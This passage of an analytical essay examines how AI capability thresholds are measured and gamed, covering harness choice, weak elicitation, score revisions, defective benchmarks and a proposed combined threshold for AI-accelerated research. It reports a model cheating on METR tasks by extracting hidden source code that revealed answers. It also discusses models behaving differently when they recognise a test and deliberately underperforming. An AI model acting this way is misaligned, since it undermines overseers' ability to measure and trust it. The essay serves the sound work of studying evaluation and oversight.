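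The scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

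ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. If a safety framework had set a capability threshold at 80%, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra reached it at every level of effort.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to find out what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. Many reports set Astra's 99.9%, from the second harness, against the 7.8% its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had printed the same comparison, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one.

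Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued for different test conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it also had a good technical case, because it uses the same settings in its own products.

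When a high score would trigger costly safeguards, a company has an interest in a low one. It could use weak elicitation, which means testing the model with worse prompts, tools or settings than users will have. A company that tested Sol without those two settings could accurately report a score about a third as high. Weak elicitation can also be an oversight. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

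### How to count a model that cheats

When METR (2026) measured Sol's time horizon, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

The result depends on what METR does with those attempts.

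| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months, even though all three estimates come from the same attempts by one model.

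Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about strong models.

METR's standard rule protects it from the suspicion that it picked the lowest figure to please OpenAI. But METR considered none of the figures robust, so it relied on judgement, using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, whose model it was assessing. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

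### When the score becomes the goal

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Among models that nobody has prepared for a particular test, those with higher scores usually have more of the ability it tests. But once a company has a reason to change the score, it can look for easier ways to do so than changing the ability, and the score then becomes a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

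Suppose a company must add expensive safeguards if its model completes at least 120 of 200 hacking tasks, and the model completes 126. The company could avoid the safeguards by making the model fail just seven more tasks. It could do this by removing from the training data a few of the kinds of software flaw that the test covers. The model would still be just as good at exploiting all the others, so it would be almost as dangerous as before.

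Companies can also raise a score without changing the model, by running a test several times and publishing the best result. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of five runs will on average score about 2.3 points above the model's mean.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived web pages to show how OpenAI changed its figures around Astra's launch. The company's post first gave Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. OpenAI changed this to 2% and later back to 4.2%. It also lowered the score it reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%.

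OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising because companies are often still adjusting the model and the test settings. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious, saying that a company could quickly rerun tests under different conditions to improve its marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document on Astra didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Some of the corrections favoured Anthropic, so the changes alone don't show that OpenAI was choosing figures to suit itself.

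A test can also be faulty before anyone tries to exploit it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems whose solutions are checked automatically. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had checks that reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer might therefore score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model could exceed that score by remembering what the checks accept. OpenAI's audit of another programming benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, also found defective tasks.

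Some distortions arise without the company intending them. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, for instance by following rules more carefully or hiding an ability. METR observed that Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation. METR warns that if later models misbehave less in tests, they may only have learned to avoid detection. This problem also affects levels described in words, because the people judging them use many of the same test results.

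### What an outsider can find out

Outsiders can discover some of these failures from public documents. For others they need access that companies rarely give.

| Failure | What an outsider needs to detect it |
|---|---|
| A company rewrites a level or its consequences | The old and new versions of the policy |
| A company stretches a description to suit a verdict | The evidence, the company's reasons and its earlier verdicts |
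| A company changes a score it has published | Archived copies of the page |
| A company reports only its most favourable test run | A complete record of the runs and their settings |
| A company uses weak elicitation | The model, and time to test it with better tools |
| The test contains defective tasks | The tasks and the marking rules |
| A model behaves differently because it recognizes the test | Extensive access to the company's internal systems, and even that may not be enough |

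Outside assessors can help with most of these, provided the company can't control what they publish. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

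Anthropic has stricter rules for the outsiders who review its risk reports. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their organization's management may have a financial interest in Anthropic. However, the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, and people within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions hold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, has been able to request a review at other times and has had to approve the reviewers.

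Publishing the reasoning behind a verdict mainly helps with qualitative levels, because earlier verdicts can serve as precedents. But readers still can't tell whether the company left out evidence against its verdict.

Secret test sets stop developers from training on the answers, but they don't restrict the other choices. ARC Prize used unpublished tasks for both of Astra's scores. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find, because only people with access can check the tasks. An auditor independent of both the test's makers and the AI companies could inspect the tasks in confidence.

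Companies can also fix the test procedure in advance, including the harness, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified beforehand. It argued that such tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This is a real difficulty, but exact rules make lapses visible. For example, when Anthropic announced the change, it also reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline.

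A company could keep most of both advantages by running the agreed procedure, publishing the result, and then adding any better test and explaining why it was needed. ARC Prize now does something similar by reporting clearly labelled scores from both harnesses. Chen would like companies to state what they changed about the test when they revise a published score.

With a numerical threshold, the company therefore exercises much of its discretion in choosing the test, tools and marking rules rather than in reaching the verdict. This is an improvement if it publishes those choices before it sees the results, because it can't yet be sure which ones will favour it. If it chooses afterwards, it may have as much freedom as it would with a vague description, and the exact figure makes that freedom harder for readers to notice.

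## The case for joining a description to numbers, with one level worked through

Combined levels join a description to numerical indicators by a fixed rule. Supporters want the description to keep assessors focused on the danger, and the numbers to limit how freely a company can interpret the description. In most proposals of this kind, a test score can prompt a closer look or show that a model is below the level, but people decide whether the model has reached it.

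### Proposals that use both

Developers typically apply two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example is doctorate-level proficiency in biology. Once a model has such an ability, the developer uses an acceptable deployment threshold to decide whether the model is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place.

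A test score can show much of what a model is able to do, but whether releasing it is acceptable also depends on how well the safeguards work, who will have access and how well society could cope with misuse. A model with the same score might be acceptable as a monitored online service but not as a free download.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose setting capability thresholds by working backwards from a harm. A company or regulator first decides how much risk of the harm it would accept. It then identifies the ways a model could lead to the harm and uses them to find the capability at which the risk would become too high. The company uses that capability as its threshold from day to day.

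For example, suppose a company won't accept an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack. It expects 50 criminal groups a year to try to use its model for such an attack, and it expects its safeguards to stop 45 of them. Each of the other five can have at most a 0.02% chance of success. Testers would need about 15,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.02%, so the company has to divide the attack into steps, test the ones it can, and estimate the rest.

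Because such estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also warn that a strict rule would reward companies for artificially low risk estimates. But setting the acceptable risk beforehand makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more once it has a model to sell. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

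Google DeepMind describes its Critical Capability Levels in words. It also runs early-warning tests for them, with alert scores set low enough that a model should trigger an alert before reaching the level.

The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to define risk tiers by capability and to make those tiers measurable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its three cybersecurity tiers "measurable thresholds" but describes them all in words. Tier 2 largely repeats the wording of the company's High level and adds that the model gives small organizations "substantial capability uplift". OpenAI doesn't attach a test or a score to any of the tiers, so two assessors could disagree about what is substantial.

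As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's rule is that tests can help rule out a level but can't establish that a model has reached it. To check whether OpenAI had followed the rule, an outsider would need to know which tests can clear a model and at what scores.

### How companies define AI that speeds up AI research

AI that greatly speeds up AI research is a good test of the combined approach, because companies already define it in both words and numbers. OpenAI worries that a major acceleration could bring new capabilities and risks faster than people can identify them and respond. The table compares four thresholds from safety frameworks with OpenAI's "automated research intern", a research goal that the company hasn't tied to any safeguards.

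| Level | What AI has to do | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI's Critical, judged by ability | Work as a superhuman research scientist | Human scientists |
| OpenAI's Critical, judged by results | Produce a generation of improvement, such as from the model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time, and keep this up for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
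| Anthropic's AI research level | Compress two years of progress into one | The pace from 2018 to 2024 |
| OpenAI's automated research intern | Do well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction | A skilled researcher |

The High and Critical definitions come from the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built the research intern. People still set its research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. It is hard to tell whether this amounts to High. An intern is less skilled than a mid-career engineer, but a researcher who can run fifty interns at once may benefit as much as they would from one engineer. OpenAI defines High by the effect on its researchers, so to find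 out, it would have to measure how much more they get done.

The numerical thresholds are harder to apply than they look. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation of improvement or explained how to compare one release with another. It adds that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had tested.

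The choice of baseline can also change the result a lot. If the 2024 acceleration that Ho and colleagues found was real, AI has since improved about twice as fast as it did during most of Anthropic's baseline period, for reasons that may have little to do with AI doing research. An assessor who looked only at pace might conclude that the level had been reached in 2024. Anthropic's level concerns what a model contributes, so the assessor also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the model.

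The forum post proposes a simpler trigger, under which OpenAI would halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. Two months of work is about 333 hours, roughly 21 times the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The gap is about 4.4 doublings, or a year and a half if horizons double every four months. The threshold is precise, but nobody can yet measure whether a model has reached it.

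### Turning a rubric into a percentage

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's share of its research more directly. In September 2026 it published an index showing what share of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Raters use a written rubric to judge whether each piece of work qualifies. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, so they may have been generous to Claude. The February figure is some evidence against this. If the raters wrongly credited Claude with leading even 2% of ordinary work, the index would have been around 2% in February. That reasoning fails if Anthropic changed raters between February and August, or if the August work was harder to judge. People could check by rating a random sample themselves. If they rated 400 pieces of work and got 26%, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way.

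On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated AI research as low. Anthropic judged that the model was well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". It reported no sustained doubling of the pace, and METR's test results were consistent with the assessment.

The index and this verdict can both be right. Suppose AI takes over 26% of the work completely, and researchers spend the time they save on the other 74%. They would then do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). For their output to double in this way, AI would have to lead half the work. If progress depends equally on researchers' output and computing power, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's two readings, doubling progress requires four times the output, so AI would have to lead three-quarters of the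 work.

Because the share reached 26% only in August, it is also weak evidence about the pace over the months before. But it leaves out any help AI gives with the work that people lead, and that help could be considerable.

METR's November estimate was higher. It put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. If the 1.9 refers to total research output and AI did its 26% share instantly, people must have been doing the rest about 1.4 times as fast as before (1.9 × 0.74 ≈ 1.4). The models Anthropic used had also improved since August.

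Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) reported the release of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's assessment. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its AI research level. METR's figure was for a different internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability and argues that Anthropic couldn't be confident in its decision.

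Anthropic's decision is compatible with a best estimate of 1.9, just below 2. Mowshowitz's objection is about uncertainty, because a range that extends to 3 doesn't rule the level out. The disagreement is partly about whether the best estimate or the upper end of the range should count, and the company could have settled that before anyone had a result.

### Writing the description

A level for AI research that combines a description with numbers could avoid some of these problems. The design below is an illustration, and its values would need testing before anyone relied on them.

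The description should name the danger, which here is that people can't keep up with AI development. It might read: "AI systems speed up a developer's research so much that a new generation of models is ready before staff have finished testing and securing the previous one." The description covers all the AI a company uses for research, including unreleased models.

The description also helps explain where a number such as "twofold" might come from. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a generation produced in a fifth of the usual time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If testing and securing a model takes ten weeks, staff fall behind once research is more than twice as fast as in 2024. They fall behind at about 1.4 times the 2024 pace if that work takes 14 weeks, and at about 2.9 times if it takes seven.

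A company could therefore stay below the level by rushing its tests. To prevent this, an outside reviewer should approve a minimum list of tests and protections in advance, and the company should count the time needed to complete all of them.

The developer then lists what AI must be able to do for the description to fit. To double the pace with the same staff, the AI has to save researchers about half their time, or more if computing power is a bottleneck. Its results must be reliable enough that checking them doesn't use up the time it saves. It probably has to complete long pieces of work alone, although a system that did an enormous number of short tasks might not need to.

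### Choosing indicators that can rule the level out

Each ability needs an indicator that nearly every system at the level would satisfy. A low result is then good evidence that a system is below the level, while a high result only means that the system needs a closer look.

| Ability | Indicator | Illustrative alarm value |
|---|---|---|
| Saves researchers' time | Reduction in working time when researchers do similar projects with and without AI | One-third |
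| Produces reliable results | Share of AI-led results that hold up when another team repeats the work | 60% |
| Completes long work alone | 50% time horizon on private AI research tasks | 14 hours |

The alarm values are below what the level would require, to give the developer time to prepare. Cutting working time by one-third corresponds to research at 1.5 times its normal pace, while cutting it by half corresponds to twice the pace. The 14-hour figure comes from the earlier safety-margin example, in which the level is set at 40 hours and horizons double every four months.

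Using several indicators reduces dependence on any one test, but the rule for combining them matters a lot. Suppose each indicator is below its alarm value for 5% of systems that have reached the level and for 70% of systems that haven't. If the indicators' errors are independent, the possible rules give these results:

| A system is cleared if | Systems at the level cleared by mistake | Systems below the level cleared |
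|---|---|---|
| Any indicator is below its alarm value | 14.3% | 97.3% |
| At least two are below | 0.7% | 78.4% |
| All three are below | 0.01% | 34.3% |

If one low result is enough to clear a system, adding indicators makes the rule less safe, because each one is another chance to clear a dangerous system by mistake. Requiring two low results is a reasonable compromise. It also prevents a system that does huge numbers of short tasks from being cleared on a low time horizon alone. Indicators may err together, for instance if a model deliberately underperforms on all of them, so the real rate of mistakes could be much higher than 0.7%.

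The developer has to publish the alarm values before it tests a model. Anthropic's recent biology tests show how hard it is to interpret a result without them. Graders estimated that the work that teams submitted with the help of Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2, its level for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know how high the estimate would have had to be to change the verdict.

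### Deciding when the indicators disagree

If at least two indicators are below their alarm values, the developer can record that the system hasn't reached the level and continue. Otherwise the developer starts preparing safeguards, and a panel compares the evidence with the description. British nuclear regulators leave similar room for judgement between two numbers. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

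The panel might have one member from the company, one from an independent testing organization and one chosen by a regulator. It treats the level as reached unless two members sign a written explanation of why the description doesn't fit. If the panel hasn't decided by a deadline, perhaps 30 days, the level counts as reached, so a company can't gain time by prolonging the argument.

The panel needs access to the company's research, because published documents won't show how long its staff take to secure a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring AI companies to have embedded evaluators, who would be well placed to supply the panel's evidence. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

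In November 2026, two indicators would have been above their alarm values for Anthropic even if its score for reliability had been low. An acceleration of 1.9 times corresponds to a reduction of about 47% in working time if it comes entirely from saved labour, and the alarm value is one-third. METR had also put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though on general software tasks. The panel would therefore have had to find out whether Anthropic could still test and secure each generation before the next one was ready, and the company could have presented evidence that it could.

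A level also needs a duty attached to it, and one of Amodei's proposals fits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggests a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. If research runs at twice the 2024 pace, a generation takes ten weeks, or 70 days. If staff need all of that time to secure a model, a 90-day wait is long enough, but a 60-day wait is ten days too short. Representative Greg Casar considers slower development insufficient and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The same description of the level could also trigger a stricter duty.

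### Replacing an indicator without moving the level

The indicators will become outdated before the description does, so the developer should decide in advance when to replace each one, such as when the best systems score above 90% or exceed the range in which the testers trust their measurements. The time horizon in this example is already close to replacement, because the alarm is set at 14 hours and METR trusts its measurements only up to 16.

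The developer should run the old and new versions of an indicator on the same systems before retiring the old one. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower result is due to the system or the new test. Judging by Costa's estimate for METR's tasks, a precise comparison may take years. Until the comparison is good enough, the developer can keep both versions and use whichever gives the more cautious result. It shouldn't replace an indicator while assessing a model that the change could clear.

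People may also want to move the level itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on superintelligence that change as confidence in safety techniques grows. A developer with better safety techniques might reasonably accept faster research. But accepting it is a decision about how much risk to take, and the developer should announce it as one, not as an update to a test.

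### Splitting a forecast into parts

A combined level also lets forecasters show why they expect it. They estimate the chance that an indicator will pass a certain value by some date, and then how likely the level is in each case:

P(level) = P(indicator) × P(level given indicator) + P(no indicator) × P(level without it)

Suppose the indicator is an outside evaluator's finding, by the end of 2027, that AI has at least doubled the pace of research at a leading company. The level is the one described above, as judged by the panel by the same date. Alice gives the indicator a 70% chance. She gives the level a 50% chance if the indicator occurs and 10% if it doesn't. All these values are invented. Her forecast for the level is

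0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38

Ben gives the indicator only a 40% chance, but he gives the level an 80% chance if the indicator occurs. Like Alice, he gives the level a 10% chance if it doesn't. His total is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, which is also 0.38. If Alice and Ben published only their totals, they would appear to agree.

Alice and Ben disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether companies' safety work could keep up with research moving twice as fast. If the evaluator reports a doubling, Alice should raise her forecast to 50% and Ben his to 80%. If the date passes without one, both should lower their forecasts to 10%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of an automated coder similarly separate the trend from the requirement.

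The estimates also show how far each forecaster trusts the indicator to rule the level out. Alice gives a 3% chance that the level arrives without the indicator, which is about 8% of the total chance she gives of it arriving (0.03/0.38). For Ben the figure is about 16%. If they both believe this, a low reading shouldn't be enough to clear a company, and they should look for how a company could reach the level without the evaluator detecting it.

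Alice can also find out which part of her forecast deserves the most work. Changing her estimate of the chance of the indicator by 10 percentage points moves the total by 4 points. The same change to her estimate of the chance of the level moves the total by 7 points if that estimate assumes the indicator, and by 3 points if it assumes no indicator. She would therefore learn more from studying how long safety work takes than from refining her view of the trend.

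### Objections to the combined approach

A figure such as 0.38 looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. Alice can address this by giving ranges. If she puts the chance of the indicator at 60% to 80%, the chance of the level given the indicator at 30% to 70%, and the chance without it at 5% to 20%, her total runs from 20% to 60%. That range may be too wide for planning, but it shows the uncertainty that the single figure hid. The alarm values can also look more exact than they are. A developer that can't say whether the right value is one-third or one-half should use one-third and publish its reasons.

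Staff can also start to rely on the indicators instead of the description. They have to report the numbers every month but may discuss the description only once a year, so they can come to treat a 32% reduction in working time as proof that nothing is wrong. The rule makes this worse because a system with two low results never goes to the panel. The developer can partly remedy this by sending the panel a few cleared systems chosen at random, without the indicator results, and asking whether the description fits. If the panel often disagrees with the indicators, the developer has to replace the indicators. This takes experts' time, and it works only if the panel's judgement is better than the tests.

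The hardest objection to answer is that the panel brings back the discretion the numbers were supposed to remove. A company that dislikes a result can argue that the indicators conflict, and the panel will then interpret phrases such as "finished testing". The default, the deadline and the written reasons limit this discretion, since the company has to persuade at least one outsider in public. A record of the panel's decisions would also help. If the panel clears nine in ten of the systems that the indicators flagged, either the alarm values are too low or the panel is too lenient, and outsiders can examine the cases to find out which.

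None of this works if the company chooses all the panel's members or can ignore its decision. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator could also appoint the panel and enforce its decisions. Under a voluntary framework, the company can still rewrite the rule when a decision becomes too expensive to follow.
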